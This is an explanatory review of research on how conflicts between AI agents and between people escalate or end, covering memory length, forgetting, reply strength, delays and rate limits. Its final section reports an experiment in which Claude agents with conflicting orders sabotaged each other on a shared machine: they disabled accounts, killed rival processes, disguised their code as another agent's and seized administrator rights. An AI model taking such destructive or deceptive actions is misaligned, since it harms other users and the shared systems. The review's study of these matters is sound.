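Changing the format of the persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by more than the 70 points between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and opponents, but rewriting the prompt could still substantially change how models rank on cooperation.

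Retaliation makes this sensitivity worse. Switching from the paragraph to the bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against fixed programs and 75 points when it played against a copy of itself. A likely reason is that each copy starts out a little less cooperative and then responds to the other's defections. The switch also had a larger effect between copies for Claude Haiku and Gemini, but a smaller one for DeepSeek.

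Ye and colleagues measured how often models cooperated, not how they responded to a defection, so forgiveness might be more or less sensitive to the prompt than their figures suggest. GPT-4 refused to forgive under nearly all changes of wording, but it did forgive when researchers told it that its partner could make mistakes. That information changed what a defection meant, not just how the prompt was formatted.

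A direct test of forgiveness would control both the provocation and the prompt's wording. *From Apology to Action* controls the provocation by telling the model how the previous round ended instead of waiting for a defection to happen in play. An experimenter could give a model the same defection under several personas, with and without a warning about mistakes, and count how often it returns to cooperation in each case.

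## Does a longer memory keep a conflict going?

Ye and colleagues found that the layout of the history shown to a model had little effect on how often it cooperated. The history length, which is the number of past rounds the model sees in a repeated game, can matter far more.

An agent with a short history might not need to forgive, because it no longer sees old offences. But an agent that forgets also fails to recognise a repeat offender, and one with no history can't reward or punish anything.

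### How much retaliation does a memory have to cause?

Even tit for tat requires players to remember their partner's last move. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes simulations in which tit-for-tat players sometimes forgot that move. The strategy lost its dominance, and populations ended up either cooperating about half the time or always defecting.

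A longer memory doesn't necessarily make a player retaliate more. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) study a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c to oneself. They look for strategies that never defect first and leave the other player nothing to gain by defecting. Under such a strategy, a player who remembers one move can cooperate after a defection with a probability of at most 1 − c/b, the usual limit on generosity. A player who counts the other's defections over the last n rounds has to lower its probability of cooperating by only c/(nb) for each defection.

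Suppose the benefit is three times the cost. A player that remembers one round has to retaliate for at least a third of defections. A player that remembers ten rounds can add a one-in-thirty chance of retaliating for each defection it remembers, so it still cooperates 97% of the time after a single defection. It remembers that defection for ten rounds, and ten chances of one in thirty add up to the same third. The longer memory spreads the retaliation over more rounds, but with either memory each defection triggers a third of a further defection on average, well below the level of 1 at which retaliation sustains itself.

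Whether a long memory is dangerous depends on whether people and models give each old offence less weight as the record gets longer. Suppose they don't, and each offence in view always adds five percentage points to an agent's chance of defecting. With two rounds in view, one offence triggers 0.1 further offences on average. With 80 rounds in view, it triggers 4, and hostility grows until the agents defect nearly all the time. The threshold is 20 rounds, where each offence triggers one more on average.

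### People who could see up to four meetings

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, tested 368 students in Beijing. It is hard to shorten a person's memory, so they hid partners' identities, which kept students from using their own memories of each other. In each of 150 rounds, a computer randomly paired students within groups of eight and showed each pair what the two had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings, depending on the session.

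Cooperation started at about 50% in every session. It sank to about 10% without a record and ended above 50% with a record of any length. It was highest, at about 60%, among students who could see two meetings. That was significantly higher than with no record or with four meetings, but the experiment doesn't show that two meetings are better than one or three.

A longer record made both hostility and peace more stable. Students who saw only defections were less likely to return to cooperation if the record covered two or more meetings instead of one. Students who saw only cooperation were less likely to defect as the record grew. One more defection in the record reduced cooperation by more than one more cooperative move raised it, and Ma and colleagues attribute the decline beyond two meetings to this imbalance. An AI agent's context window can hold a far longer record than four meetings.

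### Language models with up to 80 rounds in view

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models with history lengths from 0 to 80 rounds. Copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds and were told that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. Each copy wrote out its reasoning before every move. The researchers ran each combination of model, game and history length three times.

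One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, each of three players either keeps a point or puts it into a pot, which is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains 2 more and the other loses 2. Cooperating means naming 5. In the trust game, both players get 10 points if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, but one of them can get 20 by defecting alone.

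In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more past rounds. In 11 of those 18, the models cooperated less than half as often when they saw 80 past rounds as when they saw two. The table shows cooperation rates, in per cent, for some contrasting cases.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
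| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

Even a fairly short history can reduce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 84.9% of the time when it could see three past rounds, but only 36.2% when it could see five. The same model's cooperation can also hold steady in one game and collapse in another, so it makes little sense to call a model forgiving or unforgiving in general.

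Five of the seven models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma at every history length except zero. Liu and colleagues call such combinations immune to the curse, but these agents had practically no offences to remember. The researchers didn't insert any mistakes, so two agents that began by cooperating filled their histories with cooperation. These games therefore don't show whether the five models would hold one accidental defection against a partner for 80 rounds. The 18 declines are more informative about conflict because the agents in those cases did defect on each other.

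The models' written reasoning suggests how a long history can block reconciliation. In the trust game, when Gemma 3 12B could see only the last two rounds, it responded to a defection by cooperating to break the pattern. In round 256, with the last 80 rounds visible, the same model looked back at a long run of defections and concluded that it had no reason to change. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B could see 20 rounds and decided to contribute only after both other players had, a rule that would keep anyone from contributing first if all three followed it. A single conciliatory move is also easy to dismiss in a long history, since it makes up about 1% of 80 rounds but half of two.

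Long histories also seem to make peace last, as they did among the students. When GPT-OSS-120B could see 40 past rounds of the traveler's dilemma, it cooperated 34% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. There were only three runs, so that spread implies that one stayed almost fully cooperative while cooperation collapsed in the other two.

### Is it the length or the content?

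A long history might reduce cooperation simply because models handle long texts badly. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the history in the trust game at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. The table compares the results with those for real histories of 80 rounds and two rounds.

| Model | Cooperation with 80 real rounds | With 2 real and 78 invented rounds | With only 2 real rounds |
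|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

Cooperation rose although the text was as long as before, so the content of the history must matter. But the invented rounds raised cooperation more than the two-round history did in all five models. A false record of friendly play therefore has a larger effect than forgetting, and the middle column overstates what deleting old offences would achieve. The benefit also shrank quickly as real rounds were added back. With 40 real rounds and 40 invented ones, Llama 4 Scout cooperated only 11.6% of the time.

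A variant in the traveler's dilemma tested the effect of past defections more directly. It again kept two real rounds, but the invented history now included rounds of mutual defection, roughly as often as they had occurred in the model's own play. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time with this mixed history and 41.8% with a purely cooperative one. Both Llama models cooperated about 100% of the time with either history.

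Liu and colleagues also paired agents that could see two rounds with agents that could see 80. In the trust game, the long-memory agent cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. The game might partly explain this gap, because its two roles have different payoffs and the short-memory agent always had the same role. The public goods game has no such roles, yet a GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short memory contributed 37.7% of the time, while its two long-memory partners contributed 5.0% of the time. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, with a gap of less than one point. Its mixed groups cooperated about 90% of the time, compared with 82.6% for groups in which every agent had a short memory.

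### Does reasoning make it worse?

When Liu and colleagues told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning, some of the declines disappeared. With 80 rounds in view, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game without reasoning and 6.9% with it. But the paper highlights the game with the largest difference for each model. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% without reasoning. With 80 rounds in view, Gemma contributed to the public pot 53% of the time when it reasoned and never when it didn't. Some models seem to settle on one action when they don't reason, and that action may be hostile.

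Without reasoning, Gemma contributed 79% of the time when it could see three past rounds and 0% at every other length. That is close to its 71% with reasoning, and several other models show similar jumps at three rounds, so some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt.

Liu and colleagues counted words to find out how the models' thinking changed as histories grew. Words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common, while words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that agents lose sight of the benefits of cooperation rather than becoming more suspicious. But two agents that have defected on each other for 200 rounds have little mutual benefit to write about, so the collapse of cooperation could have caused the change in vocabulary, rather than the reverse.

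They therefore tried to change the reasoning itself by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 1,751 passages of models thinking about the future in public goods games. When the model could see 80 past rounds, cooperation in that game rose from 50% to nearly 100%. It also rose to between 96% and 100% in the other three games, which the training hadn't included.

This is the most striking of the tests, but 98% of the training passages ended in a decision to cooperate. The model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens, which would end any feud but leave the agent defenceless. A game against an opponent that keeps defecting could test this, but the model only played copies of itself. It did keep some capacity to retaliate, since 12–25% of traveler's dilemma runs at certain history lengths still collapsed into a race to undercut the other player.

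Each combination was run only three times, so individual percentages are unreliable. For example, GPT-OSS-20B contributed 5.2% of the time in the main public goods experiment with 80 rounds in view, but 21.2% in the same condition of the pairing experiment. Chance is unlikely to explain declines of 70 or 80 points, though it could explain Mistral's small decline in the trust game. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier and most are small, so newer ones may weigh old offences differently.

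### A crowd in which mistakes happen

*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) describes a simulation of 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents moved around a two-dimensional plane for 500 steps and played the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was near. Each choice had a 3% chance of flipping to its opposite, so agents sometimes defected by accident. The agents remembered between zero and three of their latest encounters with each neighbour.

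In the main version, each agent had a personality, described by scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. Cooperation fell from 90% without memory to 26% with one remembered encounter and 8% with three. When the prompt left out personalities, cooperation fell from 96% to 83% and then 51%. A mixed population probably contains some agents that are quick to defect, and the other agents remember those defections.

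The agents without memory did best, whereas the students without a record did worst. But even without memory, the agents could always see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, which is all that tit for tat requires. The simulation therefore compares knowing only a neighbour's latest behaviour with also knowing its past. Each agent also had to make a single choice for all its neighbours, so it couldn't punish one without punishing the others. That would help a feud spread, so a longer memory might do less damage among agents that can retaliate against a single neighbour.

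Hishiki and colleagues found that agents with longer memories wrote more negatively about the past, even in the first 30 steps. They take this as evidence of how the model interprets its memories. A simpler explanation is that half the agents began by defecting, so an agent with a longer record had more defections to write about.

### Erasing the record in the middle of a game

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that remembering old offences keeps a feud alive. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, four OpenAI and Google models played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. At round 14, the researchers either left the history alone, removed the opponent's defections from it, or cut it to the last three or seven rounds. Cooperation didn't recover in any of the four conditions.

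| What happened to the history | Change in cooperation afterwards (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −5.36 |
| Opponent's defections removed | −5.06 |
| Cut to the last three rounds | −4.37 |
| Cut to the last seven rounds | −7.04 |

Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence comes too late, because the agent has already settled into its behavior. The deletion did not cause the drop in cooperation, since cooperation fell by about as much in the group whose history was left untouched. There was also no mutual feud to end, because the opponent was going to defect whatever the agent did, and the agent's best reply was to defect too. Even when the history was cut to the last three or seven rounds, the agent still saw an unbroken run of defections.

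The averages also include many runs in which the models never saw any history, so there was nothing to erase. In the runs with history, cooperation fell by 10.0 points when the researchers left the history intact and by 4.2 points when they removed the defections from it. Chance could account for most of this small apparent benefit of forgetting, because the declines ranged from 0.7 to 5.9 points in the runs without history, where the four conditions were effectively identical.

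Some agents also wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in their prompts after the deletion. Their cooperation fell by 8.3 points, compared with 2.7 points for agents that wrote none. The gap was almost as wide when nothing was deleted (7.8 against 2.9 points). Reflection therefore went along with a steeper decline in both cases, and the experiment doesn't show whether it also offset the effect of the deletion.

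A better test would let two agents start feuding, erase the offences from both histories, and compare the pair with feuding pairs whose histories stayed intact. The test needs to erase both histories because, if only one agent forgets, the other's next retaliation will give the first a new offence to remember.

### Which kinds of forgetting have evidence behind them?

A short memory window has the most support. It helped people slightly and many language models a great deal, but the best length varied. With one round of memory, Gemma almost never cooperated in the public goods and trust games, but with two rounds it cooperated 74% and 51% of the time, respectively. GPT-OSS-120B did best in the trust game with three to five rounds. Outside a game there are no rounds, so a developer would have to decide how many hours or events the window should cover and test that choice on their model.

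The evidence for selectively deleting offences is indirect. Liu and colleagues showed that remembering old offences causes the harm, but they replaced the offences with invented kindness instead of only deleting them. Operators should not want to use that replacement to make an agent believe that an attacker has always been friendly.

Developers routinely use summaries, but there is no direct evidence on whether they prolong conflicts or help end them. Liu and colleagues mention them only as something to study. A summary could reduce 40 hostile acts to one neutral sentence, or it could keep the judgment that the other agent is an enemy and drop every detail that might soften it. The result probably depends on what the developer tells the model to keep.

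Forgetting makes an agent easier to exploit when its opponent never stops attacking. Before the deletion in the amnesia experiment, models without any history cooperated with the constant defector in 34% of rounds, compared with 17% for models with history. With that game's payoffs, the defector earned about 2.4 points a round against models without history and 1.7 against those with it. A short memory window prevents most of this exploitation, because it always includes a constant attacker's latest offence.

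A short memory protects less well against rare but serious attacks. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an offender that has gone back to cooperating loses 3 points for each round in which the victim punishes it. An agent that forgets after two rounds can therefore take away at most 6 points. If each attack gains the offender 10 points, it can gain by repeatedly attacking and waiting for the agent to forget. An agent may therefore need to remember serious attacks for longer, such as a deleted database for months but a deleted temporary file for only minutes.

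## Does it help to answer more weakly, more slowly or less often?

An agent that remembers an attack still has to decide how hard to hit back, how soon, and how many hostile acts to answer. If agents reply in fixed proportion to the attacks they receive, lowering that proportion can make a growing conflict fade, while delay changes only how fast the conflict grows or fades. Real participants complicate both results because they misjudge the strength of their own replies and behave differently when they expect a slow response.

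### Why an equal reply can still escalate

When two children trade blows, each often says the other hit harder. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) tested whether both could be telling the truth. Six pairs of people each rested a left index finger under a lever. A motor started each trial by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of a 25-gram object. That person then pressed on the partner's finger for three seconds, trying to match the force, and the partner responded in the same way. Neither knew the other's instructions.

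The force grew by an average of 38% per turn, and it rose significantly in every pair. After eight turns it had risen by 3.2 newtons, to more than ten times its starting level.

A second test with 12 people suggested a reason. They pressed too hard when they tried to match a force by pressing directly on their own finger, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues conclude that the brain predicts the sensations a person's own movements will cause and filters part of them out, so a force feels about half as strong to the person producing it.

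Each person in a pair therefore meant to return the force they felt, a gain of 1, but returned 1.38 times as much. The force would have shrunk if both had aimed for less than 72% of what they felt, or if one had aimed for just over half while the other still tried to match it.

The growth doesn't continue forever. In *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016) started exchanges at forces between 2 and 10 newtons. People working alone with a robot returned too much force below about 2 newtons and too little above it. Pairs separated by a curtain behaved the same way, so strong forces fell toward a middle level, and weak ones would be expected to rise toward it. In this report's terms, an exchange that settles at that level is a standing feud.

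When pairs sat face to face, by contrast, 22 of 30 people returned much less force than they had received, and the exchange quickly decayed. Either both members of a pair held back or neither did, which suggests that one person's restraint encouraged the other's. Takagi and colleagues don't know whether the restraint came from eye contact, physical closeness or seeing the partner react, none of which software agents have by default.

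Language models have no sense of touch, but they could misjudge severity for a different reason. An agent discovers damage to its own work through a string of failed tasks, while the damage it does to another agent may appear in its log as one successful command. If this makes its own acts seem milder, it will retaliate too harshly even when it intends an equal response. An experimenter could test this by asking a model to rate the severity of the same deletion, once as the victim and once as the culprit.

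### Games in which a reply can be milder than the offence

In graded versions of the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses how much to give, so a reply can be milder than the offence. Giving lowers the giver's own payoff and raises the partner's, so a player acts with hostility by giving less.

*Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy* (André and Day, 2007) describes each player by a response slope, which is how much its gift changes when the partner's gift changes by one unit. If the product of the two slopes is between −1 and 1, the players settle on a stable level. If the product is above 1, they end up giving either the maximum or the minimum, depending on where they start. The gain condition therefore applies to kindness as well as hostility.

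In mathematical models where strategies compete over many generations, selection favours a slope of exactly 1, meaning that a player gives back as much as the partner gave. This rule best protects cooperation from cheats, because anyone who gives less receives equally less in return. But it does not correct errors, so the effects of a mistake persist.

One remedy is to move only part of the way from one's own last gift towards the partner's. Suppose two players each give 10 units and one misreads a gift of 10 as nothing. The table uses André and Day's formula for players who close all, half or a fifth of the gap each round. The last column shows what a player following each rule would give to a partner who never gives anything.

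| Share of the gap closed each round | First gift after the misreading | Average gift from then on | Total given to a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| half | 5 | 7.5 | 20 |
| one fifth | 8 | 9 | 50 |

A gradual response reduces the harm from the error by four fifths, but a player who uses it loses five times as much to a real aggressor. It also never brings gifts back to 10. Further errors push gifts up or down at random, so they drift away from the best level over time. To recover fully, players have to give more than they received whenever gifts are low, and a determined defector can exploit that.

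Wahl and Nowak (1999), in *The Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached a similar conclusion about games with noise. The cooperative strategies that could resist defectors made high initial offers, always gave more than the partner had given in the previous round, and gave the full amount only if the partner did. They were thus milder than their partners but still responded to them.

*Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a less encouraging result. In its model, a generous strategy earns the most possible against copies of itself, but uncooperative strategies can always invade eventually, with or without noise. The two papers may disagree because they allow different sets of strategies. For a developer, the safer conclusion is that milder replies end accidental feuds, but protection from aggressors requires other measures, such as access controls.

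### Do language models match their replies to the offence?

There is very little evidence on this. The staged betrayal in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* comes closest to a test. The rival's output rose by 1.875 above the cooperative level, and the agent running on Gemini Pro raised its own by 1.25, two thirds as much. That ratio is higher than the 0.4 estimated from the agent's two replies but still below 1, and the agent may simply have been pursuing profit. A test of proportional response would require varying the size of the betrayal, which nobody did.

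*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) let models choose the size of a punishment. Groups of four agents, running on Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, played ten rounds of a public goods game. After each round, an agent could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12, which is practically zero.

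The agents may not have retaliated because they didn't know they had been punished. The punishment prompt that Teo reproduces lists only what each member contributed that round, not earlier punishments, and punishers were anonymous. Models of three sizes also punished high contributors more than low ones, and the option to punish lowered final contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas in human experiments it raises them by about 12. An agent with a low response gain can therefore ignore provocations and still attack others who did nothing wrong.

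Replies can also be too mild. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents had fixed strategies, such as defecting or punishing defectors. When the researchers let the language model choose the size of the punishment, defectors took over the population by the second iteration in one experiment and came to dominate in another. The paper suggests that the model chose punishments too weak to make defection unprofitable.

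A developer could set the scale of replies in advance instead of relying on the model's judgement. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* proposes that language-model agents respond to a moving average of the other side's recent behaviour, up to a fixed limit. With an average over five periods, a single act of severity 10 would count as 2 in each of five periods, which prevents one violent reply but leaves the total unchanged. The limit prevents unlimited growth, but two agents that each reply more strongly than they were treated (a gain above 1) could still climb to the limit and stay there. The paper doesn't test the rule on language-model agents.

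### How delay invites attacks and interrupts retaliation

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) tested delay on pairs of agents running on either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 simulated seconds and could change their moves every second. Each change took effect, and became visible to the other agent, after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The prompt described the delay and instructed the agents to maximise their own reward, but didn't suggest exploiting the delay. There were ten trials for each delay.

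Mutual cooperation in the last 20 seconds was highest without a delay. It fell substantially with delays of 5 or 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 or 20. Mutual defection hardly changed, but exploitation, in which one agent defects while the other cooperates, rose and then fell as the delay lengthened.

Nishimoto and colleagues explain the curve by two opposing effects. The first is that a longer delay weakens deterrence, because an agent that defects earns 5 points a second instead of 3 until the other side's reply takes effect. Agents may also mistake a slow reply for patience. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent noted that the other player hadn't retaliated, took this as willingness to keep cooperating, and defected again.

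Longer delays also had an opposite effect. These agents mostly played something close to tit for tat and often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. A defection could set off a rapid chain of exploitation and counter-exploitation when delays were short, but with long delays each step took so long that these chains became rarer.

A simple simulation with both effects produced a similar curve. Its agents played tit for tat 80% or 90% of the time. Otherwise they defected with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2 times the delay in seconds. That probability reaches its maximum of 1 at a delay of 10 or 5 seconds, respectively. Beyond that, the temptation stops growing and only the interruption of the chains can change the result. Real agents might become more tempted as delays grow further.

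The length of the game may also partly explain the recovery at long delays. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect at second 20 and the reply at second 40. The next reply would arrive just as the game ended. With a 5-second delay, there is time for about ten replies. The long delay may therefore have postponed retaliation past the end of the game rather than prevented it. Longer games could test this.

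Memory could also matter, because the agents saw only changes from the past 15 seconds. With a 20-second delay, an offence was no longer in the history when the reply arrived, so the offender could have mistaken the reply for an unprovoked attack.

### People cooperate more when they can reply at once

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, ran similar games with students in California. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment during a 60-second game. In another version, each game had eight subperiods, and players saw the other's choice only at the end of each. Mutual cooperation earned 10 points and cooperating with a defector earned nothing, while the other two payoffs varied. The table shows the median rate of mutual cooperation once players had some experience.

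| Points for defecting alone | Points if both defect | Continuous play | Eight subperiods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% |

In continuous play, people typically answered a defection in about 0.6 seconds. At that speed, even the largest temptation, 18 points a minute instead of 10, gained a defector only about 0.08 extra points before the reply. When play was divided into eight subperiods, the gain was a full point. A player who can react quickly also risks little by offering peace, because they can go back to defecting almost at once if the other player doesn't cooperate.

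Most feuds in continuous play were short. When one player broke off mutual cooperation before the last ten seconds, that player was the first to cooperate again in 82% of cases, and the other player was first in another 16%. The pair eventually resumed mutual cooperation in 85% of cases.

Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of subperiods from 2 to 60. Cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the reaction time grew, and it never developed with two or four subperiods. Unlike the language models, people showed no recovery at long delays. Experience may explain the difference, since the students played more than 30 games against changing partners and could learn that defecting early was to their advantage. The language-model agents were also all given a highly agreeable personality, and less agreeable agents might not recover either.

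Both experiments found the most cooperation when replies could be immediate, which is a strong argument against slowing all of an agent's reactions to prevent fights. The earlier mathematical result, that a delay in seeing the opponent doesn't determine whether hostility fades, assumes agents keep the same response rule, but the players in these experiments changed their behaviour because of the delay.

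Agents can also overshoot when they see the effects of their actions late. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes two AI agents that manage a mobile network and share control of a cap on its capacity. One agent tries to keep spare capacity under the cap, and the other tries to eliminate it. If measurements arrive late, each agent keeps adjusting in the same direction because it hasn't yet seen the effects of its last adjustments. An agent that acts every second on measurements five seconds old takes about five steps too many. The paper argues that the two agents will then keep pushing the cap up and down if their combined gain is above 1.

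When the researchers changed the network's load a second time, the cap moved again in three of five repetitions, and it didn't move when either agent ran alone. Five repetitions are few, but the mechanism suggests that an agent that has just acted should wait until it can see the result before acting again. That doesn't mean it should respond slowly when someone else attacks.

### Three kinds of attention limit

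An agent can answer less often because it tracks few opponents, can take only so many actions a minute, or has a small total budget. A total budget, such as the 1,000 commands that each of the two agents had, usually stops a conflict without weakening it first.

Limiting how many opponents each agent answers should help most in large groups, because it reduces the number of replies each act draws. Suppose 11 agents each answer the combined hostility of all the others with a gain of 0.6. An act of severity 10 leads to replies totalling 60 in the first round and 360 in the second. If each agent instead answers only the single most hostile act it sees, the first round still totals 60, because the other ten agents all answer the original act. The next two rounds total about 40 and 24, and the conflict dies out. However, an agent that watches only one opponent can miss a second attacker.

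A cap on actions per minute limits the rate of a conflict but may not end it. If two agents answer each hostile act with 1.5 acts on average, a limit of ten acts a minute stops the growth, but the agents can continue at ten a minute indefinitely. If the software discards replies that exceed the limit, the agent never carries out part of its retaliation. If the software queues them, the agent may go on retaliating long after the other side has stopped. A strict limit could also encourage more damaging acts, because an agent allowed one act a minute has a reason to disable an account instead of stopping a single process.

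*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes limits that apply only when trouble begins. Automatic circuit breakers would detect signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. They could then raise the cost of each transaction, restrict the fastest agents or, in the worst case, pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem. This would avoid slowing ordinary work, and charging more for each transaction might lead agents to drop replies that aren't worth the price. The proposal has not been tested on feuding agents.

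*Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, including a limit on how many disputes each agent can open and penalties that grow with repeated violations. In simulations of 500 rounds each, no agent ever reached the dispute limit or received a formal penalty, so the simulations did not test either measure. The paper notes that such rules are well established on human platforms, such as Wikipedia's limit on repeated reversals, but "lack empirical validation in the agent context".

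Attention could also fade with time, as it does in the equations in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. There, the agent's tendency to punish shrinks by a constant factor each round, grows with new offences and drops further when the rival makes a concession. If the factor were one half and the rival went back to normal without making a concession, the tendency would fall below a tenth of its starting level in four rounds. The staged betrayal didn't test this because the rival conceded immediately.

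No published experiment seems to have limited the attention of feuding language-model agents in any of these ways and measured whether the feud ended sooner. The case for attention limits rests on arithmetic and on experience with people.

### When a limit starts the fight

Scarce capacity can create conflict between agents. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

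No agent needed to be hostile for this to happen. If the system picks among incoming requests, an agent that sends twice as many improves its chances, which gives the others a reason to send more. Anthropic attributes the flood to the agents' tendency to act alike. It doesn't report retaliation, but an agent whose jobs keep failing could easily conclude that the others are blocking it on purpose.

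Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, and says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. A simpler precaution is to give each agent a fixed number of slots an hour, so that it gains nothing by flooding the queue, provided extra requests don't improve its chances. But a limit on the whole system gives agents something to fight over unless it comes with a rule for sharing.

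## What happens when agents fight over a shared system?

Agents that flood a queue with requests can take turns once someone gives them a rule for sharing, but taking turns doesn't help when each agent has orders to make a lasting change that is incompatible with the others' changes. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic created this kind of conflict and left the agents alone for hours to see what they would do.

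### Three agents and one program

Each run used four virtual machines, or simulated computers. Three copies of the same Claude model had one machine each, and the fourth machine held an application's backend, the part that runs on a server, written in Python. Each copy had orders to move the backend to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript), and at first none of them knew about the others. There were 120 four-hour runs for each model. The models included Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, the newer Opus 4.8, and two from the more powerful Mythos line, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

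The agents didn't have to be hostile for conflict to start. An agent that put its Rust version into service would displace whatever the others had installed, setting them both back. Each act could also provoke two replies, which in the mathematical model makes three agents harder to calm than two.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and what Anthropic calls a "turf war" followed. The agents sabotaged each other while protecting their own work. Some disabled the others' accounts or wrote programs that kept shutting down competing processes, and some disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic reports that the sabotage grew increasingly aggressive, so these conflicts did spiral, at least at first.

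The agents could go this far because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. One Mythos Preview agent considered taking those rights away from the other two. It noted that this would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but weighed that against an endless fight that would make the system unusable. An agent can therefore see a lockout as a way to restore order, even though the agents it locks out have good reason to see it as the worst attack so far.

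### How the runs ended

About 98% of the Mythos 5 runs (roughly 118 of 120) ended in a truce. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent forced the others out or the group reached no settlement, and dozens of these fights were still unresolved when the four hours ended. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled their conflicts within two hours.

With 120 runs, the margin of error on the Mythos 5 result reaches down to about 94%, so chance can't explain much of it. But all the runs repeated the same dispute over a backend, so the figure only measures how the model handles that situation. Mythos 5 might do much worse in a dispute over money or passwords.

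The 98% also describes only how the runs ended. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. Halfway through such a run, the conflict would have looked settled by force. The locked-out agents could do nothing, so the truce depended on the winner letting them back in.

Time to settlement is a poor measure of peacefulness for the same reason. A skilled agent can lock out its opponents within minutes, and Anthropic warns that more capable models may take forceful action sooner. The older models' times are also incomplete, because their unresolved conflicts might have ended in the fifth hour or gone on for days.

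### From sabotage to apology

In the runs that ended well, the agents at first read the others' interference as hostility, but later recognised that the others had orders that contradicted their own, and stopped escalating. Many then apologised in text files or in commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. They removed their malicious programs, explained how the conflict had come about and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had behaved badly by hiding a program from its peers, who had behaved with integrity.

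Contrition couldn't have prevented these fights, because each agent had only done its job when the others first attacked it, so it had no error to accept punishment for. An agent could be contrite about sabotage, because it knew when it had hidden a program. The apologies also came with a clean-up that the others could check, unlike the apologies in *From Apology to Action*.

GPT-4 also became more forgiving when researchers gave it an innocent explanation for a defection, but some of the coding agents worked one out themselves.

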